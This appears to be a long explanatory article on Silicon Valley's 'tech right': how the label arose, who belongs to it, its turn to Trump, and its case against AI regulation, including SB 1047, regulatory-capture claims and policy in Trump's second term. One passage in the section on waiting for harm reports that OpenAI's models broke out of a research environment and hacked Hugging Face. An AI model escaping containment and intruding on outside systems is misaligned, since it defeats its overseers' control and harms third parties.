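# The "tech right": Silicon Valley's turn to Trump and the fight over AI regulation

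## Where the label came from and whom it covers

"Tech right" is a label for American technology founders and investors who moved to the political right, most visibly by backing Donald Trump for president in 2024. The people most often named are Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and bought Twitter in 2022; David Sacks, an investor and former PayPal executive; and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests in young technology companies. Much of their stated case was opposition to new rules on cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence. Writers who use the label disagree about whom it covers, and even about whether those people believe the same things.

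The move drew attention because Silicon Valley had previously favored Democrats. From about 2000 on, it sent them 70 to 80 percent of its political donations, according to RealClearBooks' *The First Tech Right* (2025), while industries such as banking and finance split their donations evenly or favored Republicans.

The group's best-known quarrel is with people who work on AI safety, the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. Much of their worry concerns frontier models, the most capable at a given time, which a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build at great expense. The two camps have closely connected origins. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* begins their history around 1995 with the Extropians, a mailing list of people who wanted technology to lift the limits on human life. A teenager on the list, Eliezer Yudkowsky,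 argued a few years later for reaching superhuman intelligence as fast as possible. By 2001 he was working on how to make such a machine benevolent. He never found an answer that satisfied him, and he now wants AI development to stop. The community that gathered around his writing on the website LessWrong took the prospect of human-level AI seriously long before most people did. At a party in 2010, Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to the investor Peter Thiel, who gave them their first major investment within weeks.

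### A friendlier word for TESCREAL

The phrase "tech right" entered circulation through a 2023 newsletter essay by the political writer Richard Hanania. RealClearBooks says he seems to have coined it, but in his 2026 opinion piece *Why the Tech Right Failed*, Hanania claims only that he was the first writer to popularize it. The weaker claim is safer because anyone could have combined two such ordinary words earlier. The essay probably dates from about June 2023, because the writer John Ganz called it recent in *Blood and the Machine*, a post on Unpopular Front that also discusses Tucker Carlson's new Twitter show, which began that month.

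Hanania wanted to replace TESCREAL, an acronym that two critics, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, had coined for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four movements look to technology to remake or outgrow the human condition. Rationalism here means the LessWrong community. Effective altruism tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, and longtermism is the view that our effects on the far future matter enormously in ethics. Gebru and Torres treat the seven as one group with shared origins, and argue that its adherents use the threat of human extinction to justify expensive or harmful projects.

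The acronym TESCREAL has some merit as a description of beliefs but is a poor guide to partisan politics, because it groups Yudkowsky with Andreessen although they agree on very little about AI. Troy, in *The Wide Angle*, used it to explain Silicon Valley's rightward turn and gave Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried as his examples. But Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed crypto exchange FTX, was one of the largest Democratic donors of 2022.

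Hanania, in *Understanding the Tech Right*, thought the critics had noticed something real and given it an ugly name. He offered his own in the open hope of helping the people it described, on the reasoning that a few politically active entrepreneurs look more powerful once the public sees them as a movement. His definition is short. The tech right joins the right's acceptance of inequality to the left's openness to change, and he called that corner of politics "the sweet spot for support for capitalism." Part of the acceptance of inequality, in his telling, is a belief that biology does much to determine how individuals and groups fare. (Hanania's own history bears on this. Around 2010 he wrote under a pseudonym for white supremacist outlets, writing he has since disavowed.)

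Hanania also distinguished the tech right from libertarians and conservatives. Libertarians oppose almost all government spending, whereas the tech right supports spending on science and cutting-edge technology and wants tougher policing than many libertarians do. It differs more from conservatives. It favors legal immigration, IVF and gene editing, and Hanania denied that it was "conservative" in any meaningful sense. He still expected the alliance to hold, because many in the tech right had come to identify with the Republican side and played down their differences with it, "even within their own heads."

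This first version lacks both the support for Trump and the hostility to AI safety that later readers take for granted. Hanania listed Musk, Sacks and the investor Joe Lonsdale as supporters of Ron DeSantis, the Florida governor then challenging Trump for the Republican nomination, and wrote that the Silicon Valley crowd was backing the most plausible opponent of "wokeness" who wasn't Trump. He also wrote that some members thought the "AI doomers" had a good argument, even if they usually considered climate change and misinformation overblown, and he saw nothing inherently right-wing or left-wing in worrying about extinction. He listed grievances about campus and corporate diversity politics, disorder in San Francisco, hostile press coverage and prolonged Covid restrictions, but not about AI regulation.

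### Thiel, Vance and the accelerationists

PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel backed Trump in 2016, when almost nobody else of his standing in Silicon Valley would, and spent the following years building up younger allies. JD Vance met Thiel as a student at Yale Law School in 2011, after Thiel gave a talk there, and later worked for Mithril Capital, an investment firm Thiel had co-founded. In 2022, Vance ran for the Senate in Ohio and Blake Masters, who had helped run Thiel's private office and foundation, ran in Arizona. Thiel gave more than $10 million to committees supporting the two, according to the Mises Institute's *FREE RADICALS*. The Intercept (2022) described him as the main source of money for a wider "New Right" of podcasters, writers and online philosophers. Vance won but Masters lost, and Hanania took Masters's defeat as a sign that the tech right should fund politicians rather than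 run for office itself.

The hostility to AI safety came from a different source, effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which started on Twitter in late 2022. Its best-known early voice was an anonymous account called BasedBeffJezos. Justen quotes the founding idea, which borrows from physics and holds that the universe favors civilizations that get better at finding and using free energy, so people should embrace that tendency and build AI. The account's owner was also content for intelligence to leave biological bodies behind if that was necessary to reach the stars.

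Effective accelerationism (e/acc) spread through its attitude, and few investors needed its thermodynamic argument. The name conveyed much of that attitude because it is a jab at effective altruism. By then, leading effective altruists regarded rogue AI as the gravest threat of the century, and their donors were funding a good deal of AI safety work. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes the disagreement as one of method. AI safety advocates want to avoid risks before acting, while accelerationists hold that people learn about a technology only by pressing on with it. The essay also says that e/acc caught on among technologists outside AI because it gave them an answer to a decade of public complaint about their industry.

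In October 2023 Andreessen set out this attitude in the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto." The Upheaval's *The Rise of the Right-Wing Progressives*, an essay by the conservative writer N.S. Lyons, quotes it at length. Andreessen argued that everything good comes from growth and that only technology can keep growth going forever. Because intelligence produces technology, he saw AI, which multiplies intelligence, as the nearest thing to a universal problem solver. He concluded, in his most quoted claim, that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives," and he counted deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented as a form of murder. On that premise, someone who asks for a pause to check a frontier model for dangers is doing harm, however good the motive. The claim assumes that the danger from going fast is small, which AI safety researchers dispute.

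Andreessen's firm also had a more patriotic slogan, "American Dynamism," its name for investing in defense, aerospace, manufacturing and other businesses that it believes serve the national interest. With both slogans, investors could describe their portfolios as serving humanity or the United States, depending on the audience. Justen, who discloses that his employer takes money from a major funder of AI safety, writes that fewer people identify as e/acc now than at its peak in 2024, and that the tech right absorbed its spirit as Silicon Valley moved toward Trump. That order of events would explain why Hanania's essay could include believers in AI risk, while later uses of his term mostly exclude them.

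### The summer of 2024

The public turn to Trump took about six weeks. On June 6, 2024, Sacks hosted a fundraiser for Trump at his home in San Francisco. On July 13, shortly after a gunman wounded Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, Musk endorsed him. On July 15, Trump chose Vance, who had worked in Thiel's circle, as his running mate. The next day Andreessen and Horowitz announced on their podcast that they would support Trump, mainly citing the interests of start-ups, or "Little Tech." By July 17 the economics writer Noah Smith had published a post titled "Understanding the new Tech Right." In October, Horowitz told his staff that he would also give money to support Kamala Harris, whom he considered a friend.

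The usual explanation for the timing of the turn to Trump is that Joe Biden's administration moved too far left, particularly on antitrust enforcement, and drove away people who were socially liberal but libertarian by temperament. *How liberals lost tech* (McGillis, 2026) summarizes this explanation and then disputes it. The turn also came in lean years for venture capital. US funds raised a record $173 billion in 2022, but fundraising fell by 60 percent in 2023, according to The New York Review of Books, which partly blames rising interest rates. Investors with fewer chances to sell their holdings had more reason to object to regulators who might block a merger or a crypto product. This is suggestive at best, because the lean years also hit Democratic investors, most of whom did not switch sides.

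The rightward move was among people who own and finance tech companies, and their employees mostly didn't follow. In 2024 the New York Review of Books described Trump's supporters as a minority even of the tech elite, and noted that Biden had won 72 percent of the vote in Santa Clara County, the heart of Silicon Valley, in 2020. Harris still won about two thirds of it in 2024. Hanania, who had reason to make the movement look large, conceded in his first essay that most tech entrepreneurs were not conservative and that tech employees gave overwhelmingly to Democrats. He saw something closer to an even split only among chief executives and corporate political committees. *Uncanny Valley* (Dublin Review of Books, 2025) also reports that tech workers were still voting heavily Democratic after Trump's return, but gives no figures.

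### Who belongs

Even among owners, it is hard to tell who belongs to the tech right. Attending Trump's second inauguration is weak evidence, because it took little commitment and a company head with government contracts or a pending lawsuit had reasons to go other than conviction. RealClearBooks reports that many observers nonetheless saw the row of technology chief executives there as the culmination of the whole shift.

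Jasmine Sun, who writes about Silicon Valley, complained at jasmi.news around the start of 2025 that left-wing commentators were assigning founders to the tech right simply because founders are bosses. Her example was the people who had just been defending visas for skilled workers against Trump's nationalist supporters. She thought many of them would call themselves Democrats or independents, and she bet that a good number had voted for Harris, though she told readers to give everything in the post about 50 percent confidence. She described the tech right as one faction of a "progress coalition" that crosses party lines and also includes "abundance liberals," e/accs and "American dynamists." She stressed that "a coalition is not an ideology." These people agree on research funding, competing with China and making it easier to build housing and power plants, but they needn't agree on anything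 deeper.

Balaji Srinivasan, a crypto investor on Hanania's original list, had his own doubts about the name. Shortly before the 2024 election, he said that he and his allies were to the capitalist right of the Democrats but might find themselves to the internationalist left of the Republicans after the vote. He saw them as a "counter-elite" that had given up on universities, newspapers and government agencies and had no natural home in either party.

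McGillis divides the group in two. He sees Andreessen and Horowitz as disappointed liberals who made a bargain with Trump to get deregulation. Thiel, he argues, is different because his hostility to established institutions is sincere and long predates Biden; in a January 2020 email, Thiel was already writing about a "broken generational compact" that had frozen younger Americans out. On this account, populism is what draws technologists like Thiel to Trump. The distinction complicates forecasts of how the alliance with Trump will end, because most commentators set the tech right against the populist right, the part of Trump's coalition that distrusts large companies and wants less immigration and more protection for workers and families. A column in The Japan Times (2025), by a writer who had just interviewed both Andreessen and the populist strategist Steve Bannon, called the tension between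 the two camps potentially one of the deepest in the coalition. If McGillis is right, some members of the tech right belong to both camps.

The best evidence that the label refers to a real group is that many of these men talked politics in private group chats. Smith (2025), in *The Tech Right is not succeeding*, describes these chats, whose members included his own podcast co-host and Srinivasan, a friend from college. He compares them to the clubs where conservative businessmen met in 1935 to rail against the New Deal. Hanania was in such chats too and says he could follow the members' reactions to the news minute by minute. People who talk that often can act together without sharing a philosophy, so the label seems worth keeping for the network even where its members share no doctrine.

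### Rival names, and a coiner's regret

Lyons proposed "right-wing progressive" instead. By "right-wing" he meant someone who values hierarchy over equality, and by "progressive" someone who expects the future to be better than the past and sees little in the past worth keeping. Hanania's definition is almost identical, but he wanted conservatives to welcome these rich newcomers, while Lyons warned that people who want to overcome nature and hold no tradition sacred are not conservatives' allies. He added that they aren't really libertarians, since they would accept free markets, an authoritarian state or a monarch, whichever delivered the most progress. An essay in Compact adopted his term and disagreed with commentators who had called the same figures "reactionary."

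Ganz preferred the term "reactionary modernism," from the historian Jeffrey Herf's 1984 book about engineers and nationalist thinkers in Weimar and Nazi Germany who wanted advanced industry without liberalism, democracy or equality. He had been writing about the turn since 2022, at first calling it "bossism," which he explained as owners' wish to take back control from employees they considered woke. His comparison with the 1920s has some support because Andreessen's manifesto paraphrases Filippo Marinetti, the Italian futurist who became a fascist. By Ganz's own account, the comparison fits Thiel much better than Musk, who he thought had stumbled into the position. A shared taste for Marinetti is also weak evidence for Ganz's prediction that these investors' politics would end in something like fascism and antisemitism.

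Blunter names followed. KQED devoted a program to "broligarchy" and "techno-fascism," in which the historian Margaret O'Mara called "broligarchy" "a delicious term." "Nerd Reich" is the title of a book by the journalist Gil Durán, one of six on Silicon Valley politics that Compact reviewed together. Such anxiety is older than the tech right. Transnational Institute's *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants* goes back to the 1990s and the investment guru George Gilder, who combined enthusiasm for the internet with attacks on feminism.

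Hanania himself had soured on the group by October 28, 2024, a week before the election, when he published *The Catturd to Silicon Valley Billionaire Pipeline Must Be Broken* (Hanania, 2024). (Catturd is a popular pro-Trump account on X, the name Musk gave Twitter.) He wrote that he had expected clever entrepreneurs to make the right smarter, but the right had made them dumber. He complained that successful businessmen kept falling for fake news. By 2026 he was calling the tech right a failure. He argued that its members had come to distrust journalists and experts so completely that they relied on worse sources, citing Andreessen's statement that he gets his information from old books, podcasts, AI models and X. Hanania's evidence is partly private, and he has fallen out with people he used to admire, so his portrait may be harsher than an outsider's. But he had predicted in print that they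 would make the right more technocratic and less populist, and he says plainly that they didn't.

The name is still in use, though he no longer approves of it. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a field guide updated three days after the November midterm elections, lists "Tech Right" without quotation marks as one of six factions in AI politics, alongside AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. It defines the faction by its views on AI, namely that the technology will bring abundance, that regulation protects established companies and helps China, and that one federal law should override state laws. In an earlier edition, Gage noted that this faction takes the word "safety" to mean an attempt by big companies to capture the regulators. Support for Trump no longer defines the faction, and its main political network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.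 The network's largest donors include Andreessen, Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who according to Justen reportedly once organized a LessWrong reading group.

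## The argument against AI regulation

Eleven days before they endorsed Trump, Andreessen and Horowitz published *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), a political program for their firm. In it, they called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups and promised to judge politicians of either party on that issue alone.

Much of the text explains why American power depends on start-ups, but it also makes specific complaints about the government. Andreessen and Horowitz wrote that regulators had used investigations, prosecutions and threats to hobble the crypto industry, and were now getting permission to do the same to AI. They also said regulators were pressing banks to drop founders the regulators disliked, and they objected to the administration's plan to tax unrealized capital gains, meaning increases in the value of something the owner hasn't sold. They wanted all this to stop,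 but they drafted nothing to replace it. Their proposals were mostly about nuclear power, defense work for new companies and more visas for skilled foreigners.

They also complained that regulators were stopping large companies from buying start-ups. This fits badly with a program that sets Little Tech against Big Tech. A venture capital fund makes much of its money when a bigger company buys one of its start-ups, so a16z needs large companies to be free to buy them.

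### What they held against Biden

On the endorsement podcast, Andreessen called the tax proposal "the final straw" (Fortune, 2024). The proposal set a 25 percent rate for people worth more than $100 million. Founders can be worth that much on paper but have little cash, and Andreessen said such founders would have to keep selling parts of their companies to pay the tax. He predicted that venture capital would end. The Treasury's published plan partly addressed his objection by letting people whose wealth was mostly in hard-to-sell assets defer the tax on those assets in return for a later charge.

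Under Gary Gensler, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) treated many crypto tokens as securities, whose issuers must register and publish their finances. Crypto companies said the existing forms didn't suit them and asked for new rules, but the SEC mostly sued them one at a time. Andreessen called this approach a "brutal assault on a nascent industry." He and Horowitz also objected to Biden's veto of a measure that would have made it easier for banks to hold customers' crypto. Fortune noted that neither man mentioned the fraud at FTX, which was a major cause of the scrutiny.

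Their AI complaint concerned an executive order that Biden had signed in October 2023. It required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a scale no company was then known to have reached, and to share the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them, but nobody needed a license. Andreessen said that the administration would "enshrine basically an OPEC of AI," a reference to the oil producers' cartel. He also said that White House officials had told him they could classify whole areas of mathematics, as the government once did with nuclear physics. That claim rests on his own account. The order created no cartel, so his OPEC comparison holds only as a prediction that reporting requirements would lead to licensing.

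### From warning to cartel

The forecast depends on the idea of regulatory capture. In the agenda, Andreessen and Horowitz describe companies that start small, become dominant and then "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by getting the government to pass rules that newcomers can't meet.

Applied to AI, the argument is that when people at the leading laboratories warn that their technology could be catastrophic, worried officials respond by requiring licenses, audits and certificates. Compliance costs every company roughly the same amount, so one with billions in revenue can easily afford it, while a start-up has to spend money on lawyers that it needed for engineers. Open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use and alter, are even worse off because they can't control what strangers do with a copy. The companies that raised the alarm end up with the market to themselves,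 and critics conclude that they issued the warnings for this purpose.

Much of this is ordinary economics. In *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (The Patriot Post, 2026), the conservative columnist Erick Erickson argued that an audit is a fixed cost, whereas legal liability grows with what a product does. He added that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked Congress for audits without mentioning liability. Erickson disclosed that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column, so its figures need checking. Licensing keeps newcomers out better than most rules do, and critics could also point out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful models.

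But lawmakers can write rules whose costs fall mainly on large companies. In an August 2026 post on X, Amodei said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leaders and help smaller rivals. His example was SB 53, a California law Anthropic supported, which he said exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. A start-up that wants to challenge OpenAI must eventually outgrow the exemption, but by then it is spending so much on computing power that it can afford an auditor.

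Regulation can also give large companies an advantage without creating a cartel. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, which chains probably find easier to follow. The comparison is imperfect because a restaurant doesn't need billions of dollars' worth of computer chips. But that cost would concentrate the AI industry even if governments did nothing, as Amodei argued in the same post.

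The argument is weakest where it infers motive from effect. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged from long experience of corporate spin that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark weren't faking their fears, though that is one journalist's impression. The history is better evidence, since Yudkowsky was worrying about superhuman AI by 2001, long before any of these companies had a product to protect. A warning can also be true even if it benefits the people giving it, as when smoke detector makers warn about house fires.

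### The test case: SB 1047

A California bill, SB 1047, put the argument to the test in 2024. Written by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, it would have required developers of the largest AI models to check whether their models could cause "critical harm," such as helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction or carry out a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. Developers would also have had to protect their models from theft, be able to shut them down, and hire an outside auditor. The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, as Fortune (2024) reported.

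Wiener first defined the models SB 1047 covered by computing power alone, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. He then added the condition that training must also have cost at least $100 million. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said in Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*.

The venture firm disagreed. In a letter to Wiener dated August 2, a16z (2024) called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because even young AI companies routinely spent more than that on training. It pointed out that many start-ups, including several of its own, had raised well over $100 million. But the threshold applied to spending on a single model, not to the total a company had raised. The firm also found three models that already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, the bill's lower threshold for altered versions of covered models. They were made by Google, Meta and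 OpenAI, though the figure for OpenAI's model was an estimate.

Its complaint about altered models was stronger. Many small companies fine-tune an open model, which means training it a little further for their own purpose. At the time, the bill set a computing threshold for fine-tuned models but no minimum cost. The firm argued that anyone who changed a covered model in ways other than fine-tuning would fall under the law however little they spent. It was also right that developers had to sign a safety certificate under penalty of perjury, a crime, although Wiener had called talk of criminal liability for founders misleading. He could say that only deliberate lies would count, but a16z argued that nobody can swear with confidence to the size of a risk that experts dispute.

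Other claims were wrong. Lovely's *Lies and deception* reports that a16z said developers would have to prove their models couldn't possibly be used for the hazards the bill listed. The bill required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty.

In mid-August, Wiener rewrote much of the bill. He replaced the criminal penalty with civil ones, exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning, dropped a planned state agency with power to change the thresholds, and lowered the standard from "assurance" to "reasonable care." These changes met several of a16z's main objections and made the danger to small companies a much weaker reason to oppose the bill. The firm still opposed it. This doesn't prove bad faith, because a16z had other reasons, including a belief that the state should regulate the use of AI rather than its development.

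The capture theory also predicts that market leaders will support rules like these, because the rules would entrench them, but most did not support this bill. TechNet, a trade association that represents many of the large companies, opposed it, and so did the AI Alliance, a coalition backed by Meta and IBM. OpenAI wrote to Wiener opposing it. Anthropic was "ambivalent," in Amodei's word. A defender of the theory can reply that the companies were holding out for weaker federal rules. That is possible, but then the theory is consistent with both support and opposition, so the companies' behavior is not evidence for it.

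Andreessen sat on Meta's board, and Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) found his defense of Little Tech unconvincing for that reason. On SB 1047, though, Meta and many start-ups wanted the same thing. Meta gave away its Llama models, and small companies built on them. The AI Alliance argued in an open letter, reported in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, that the bill would penalize developers for what others did with a downloaded model. Start-ups stood to lose if Meta stopped publishing its models, so they had their own reason to share its position.

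Opposition also extended well beyond the tech right. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote that the bill still had substantial problems after the August changes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. His main stated objection, nearly the opposite of a16z's, was that it covered only the most expensive models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

### China, and waiting for harm

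Opponents of regulation also argue that rules would help China. In its letter to Wiener, a16z wrote that Chinese developers were rapidly catching up and that this was the worst time for new burdens. Sacks said in August 2026 that an AI agency, which he called "a DMV for AI," would keep models waiting for approval while China accepted no such limits.

A two-week test would do little harm to the United States' lead in AI, while a year-long one could end it, but Sacks does not distinguish between the two in his argument. Kahn also noted that China already has stricter rules than the United States on data labeling and on marking AI-generated content. Congress could address the fear that China will overtake the US military by exempting models built for national security, though Kahn thought that a bad idea.

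The second argument is that governments should wait until AI does some harm and then regulate the harmful use. On the endorsement podcast, Horowitz compared AI rules to banning the first automobiles because somebody might one day build one that went 500 miles an hour and that nobody could control. In *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, Perault and McCune (2025) made the same case for a16z more calmly, favoring rules on harmful use over rules on model development. The firm told Wiener that existing law already covers much of this harmful use, because making a bioweapon or attacking a computer network is a crime whatever tools the criminal uses.

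This approach is sensible for most software, but it suits AI safety concerns badly, because some of the feared harms could be too large to learn from and others could happen before a model has any users. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A law against misuse would do little about such a case, because no customer misused anything. Horowitz had said that when things started happening that needed regulation, "then we should regulate them," and the break-in seems to be one of those things.

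### Sacks's charge in September 2026

Sacks, by then an outside adviser to Trump, had been alleging regulatory capture for some time. In October 2025, when he was the White House's AI and crypto czar, he accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Clark called the attack "perplexing," according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Vance had suggested something similar in Paris in February 2025, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

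The argument resumed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Amodei then proposed that the leading companies slow down together and give outside evaluators desks in their offices. Altman committed OpenAI to the same access within a day. Trump dismissed AI executives' calls for regulation as a "hoax," and Sacks told a Washington audience that he recognized a "fear-mongering playbook" and blamed advocacy campaigns and the media for the fears, according to *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by 'fear-mongering playbook'* (Rozen, 2026). *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he elsewhere blamed the leading companies and suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated."

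The evidence for orchestration is thin. Erickson's column reports that The Wall Street Journal had the story 18 minutes before Coxon posted it, and that the first accounts to spread his post belonged to groups funded through an Anthropic investor. Neither fact suggests that Coxon was insincere, since people who want attention for a resignation often brief a newspaper first, and people who share a fear tend to fund and repost one another.

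Sacks had a stronger argument about competition law. He accused the companies of trying to form a cartel, and Amodei had himself written that for antitrust reasons it would help if the government mediated their talks. Antitrust law exists to prevent agreements among rivals such as one to slow down. But Sacks also called the plan "another bid for regulatory capture," and the two charges are in tension. If only the leaders slow down, the others catch up. The plan protects the leaders only if the law also holds back the companies behind them, and Amodei says he doesn't want that.

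Sacks argued that new regulation was unnecessary because developers would be "liable" if their products caused problems. But a16z had told Wiener in 2024 that developers have only limited liability under existing law, because contracts with users often bar claims for purely financial losses, and had objected to SB 1047 partly because it would create more liability. Anyone who wants liability to replace regulation has to explain why existing liability is strong enough.

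People outside Sacks's side are also suspicious of the companies. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thought Trump was a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but also warned readers not to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Musk, the exception

Musk does not fit this pattern well because he has called for AI regulation for years. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. In August 2024, weeks after endorsing Trump, he wrote on X that California should probably pass SB 1047, though he called it a tough decision that would upset some people. His own AI company would have had to comply with the bill. He has put the chance of AI ending humanity at 10 to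 20 percent, and in February 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that it was about 20 percent.

Musk is also building AI. He incorporated his company xAI in the same month that he signed the pause letter, and a16z later invested in it. When he presented xAI in July 2023, he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but he considered a pause unrealistic and would try to build it well. His approach to safety is to build an AI whose main goal is to find the truth. He expects such an AI to keep humans around because a world with them is more interesting than one without them. Few AI safety researchers would accept a plan that rests on this hope about how a machine would reason.

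Musk was warning about AI long before he had a company that could gain from it. This is a flaw in any charge that he was seeking regulatory capture in 2023, when he was starting well behind OpenAI, a company he had co-founded and fallen out with, and a pause in frontier development would have given him time to catch up. Sacks's capture charge against Anthropic has the same flaw.

### Explanations of motive

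Critics of the tech right also question its motives. Mike Masnick, writing in Techdirt, thinks that Andreessen and Horowitz mainly wanted access. He cites their own podcast, in which they complained that Biden wouldn't meet them and that Gensler had ignored at least half a dozen requests. They also described with obvious pleasure a three-hour dinner with Trump and a visit from his daughter Ivanka. Masnick goes too far when he concludes that policy was never the real complaint. By their own account, the two had met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, so they weren't shut out, and they wanted to discuss crypto policy with Gensler. The podcast is good evidence that the snub hurt, but it doesn't show whether they mainly wanted to be heard or to get something.

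Some evidence also supports ideology as a motive. In The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, recorded about a month after the 2024 election, Andreessen said he had spent six years rebuilding his worldview after Trump's first victory. He credited James Burnham, a communist turned conservative who argued that a small elite rules every society, and he agreed that he had joined a new elite against the old one. He gave this account after his side had won, which tends to make a change of mind look more principled. But his Techno-Optimist Manifesto, which opposed any slowing of AI, came out nine months before he endorsed Trump.

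Andreessen's comments support John Ganz's theory of "bossism," which holds that owners wanted to regain control of their employees. Andreessen told The Free Press that Silicon Valley had led a "soft authoritarian" social revolution, and that people were finally realizing it was all right to hire on merit. In January 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that employees had gone "feral" during Trump's first term and that some companies had feared riots on their campuses. Owners and staff seem to have differed over AI rules too. A California State Senate press release cited polls in which tech workers favored SB 1047 even more than the general public did, though the release came from the bill's sponsor, who had reason to choose favorable polls.

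The simplest explanation is that they meant what they said about policy, and their political spending is useful evidence. *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (Karpf, 2024) reports that by July 2024 a16z had put nearly $50 million into political committees, most of it into the crypto industry's main one. Andreessen said the tax proposal "tipped me hard." AI regulation was one of their three main examples, but this evidence suggests that crypto and taxes influenced them more.

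## The tech right and the second Trump administration

On crypto and taxes, the tech right got most of what it wanted within six months of Trump's return to office in January 2025. Biden's plan to tax unrealized gains was dead. The budget law that Trump signed on July 4 raised the amount of profit that founders and early investors could shield from tax when they sold shares in a qualifying small company from $10 million to $15 million. After Gensler left, the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange.

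On July 18 Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first federal law on stablecoins, crypto tokens designed to hold a fixed value, usually a dollar. Issuers must hold a dollar in cash, short-term government debt or similar assets for every dollar of tokens, and publish their reserves monthly. In return, an approved stablecoin does not count as a security. The law gave one part of the industry the written rules it had asked Gensler for. About a hundred House Democrats voted for it, so a change of president probably won't undo it.

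The gains on AI came mostly from Trump's own orders, which are easier to reverse. On his first day he revoked Biden's AI order, and three days later he told three officials, including Sacks, to write an action plan. Trump had named Sacks his adviser on AI and crypto the month before. Sacks took the job as a "special government employee," which limited him to 130 days' work in a year, and remained a partner in his investment firm, Craft Ventures. Sriram Krishnan, a partner at a16z, advised on AI policy, and Scott Kupor, a16z's first employee, took over the federal personnel office.

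The White House asked companies what its AI Action Plan should contain. Most warned about China and asked for fewer rules, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump's call for AI deregulation gets strong backing from Big Tech*. The plan, released on July 23, 2025, listed more than 90 measures, including faster permits for data centers, support for open models and promotion of American AI abroad. It also advised agencies to consider a state's AI rules before giving that state AI-related money.

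The plan paired deregulation with instructions for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks such as cyberattacks. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) quotes the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who called the administration's approach "not the absence of AI regulation but its rearrangement," because it worked through trade, immigration and industrial policy. In hindsight, her description looks more accurate than the usual one, "hands-off."

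The techno-optimists and the populist right had already clashed once when Vance told a16z's American Dynamism Summit in March 2025 that he was "a proud member" of both camps and that people were wrong to think the two must collide. The foreign policy scholar Walter Russell Mead, who reports the speech, notes that many observers saw the alliance as purely transactional.

### Visas for skilled workers

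The H-1B visa lets American employers hire foreigners for jobs that need a degree. The government makes 85,000 new visas available to companies each year and holds a lottery because they ask for many more. Technology companies are the heaviest users.

The quarrel began on December 22, 2024, when Trump announced Krishnan's appointment. Laura Loomer, an activist close to Trump, attacked Krishnan for having called for an end to per-country limits on green cards. Sacks defended him, as did Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy, a biotech founder whom Trump had chosen to cut government spending alongside Musk. Bannon called the H-1B program a scam that let employers replace Americans with cheaper labor. Within a week Trump sided with Musk, saying he had always liked the visas.

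Nine months later, in September 2025, Trump changed course and set a $100,000 charge on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country. By a16z's own reasoning about fixed costs, this was the worst kind of rule. The charge was closer to a simple defeat for Little Tech than for Musk, who had suggested during the quarrel that making the visas more expensive would help stop abuse.

### The state AI moratorium

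In May 2025, House Republicans added to their budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state and city laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The ban exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. It would have blocked existing rules, such as Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems, without replacing them with a federal rule.

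Sacks and a16z supported the moratorium, as did several of the largest AI companies. They argued that a small company could not comply with fifty different sets of rules. Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley campaigned against it, and 17 Republican governors signed a letter asking the Senate to remove it. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene admitted that she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the provision and would otherwise have voted no. Amodei also opposed the moratorium, calling ten years far too long for a technology changing this quickly.

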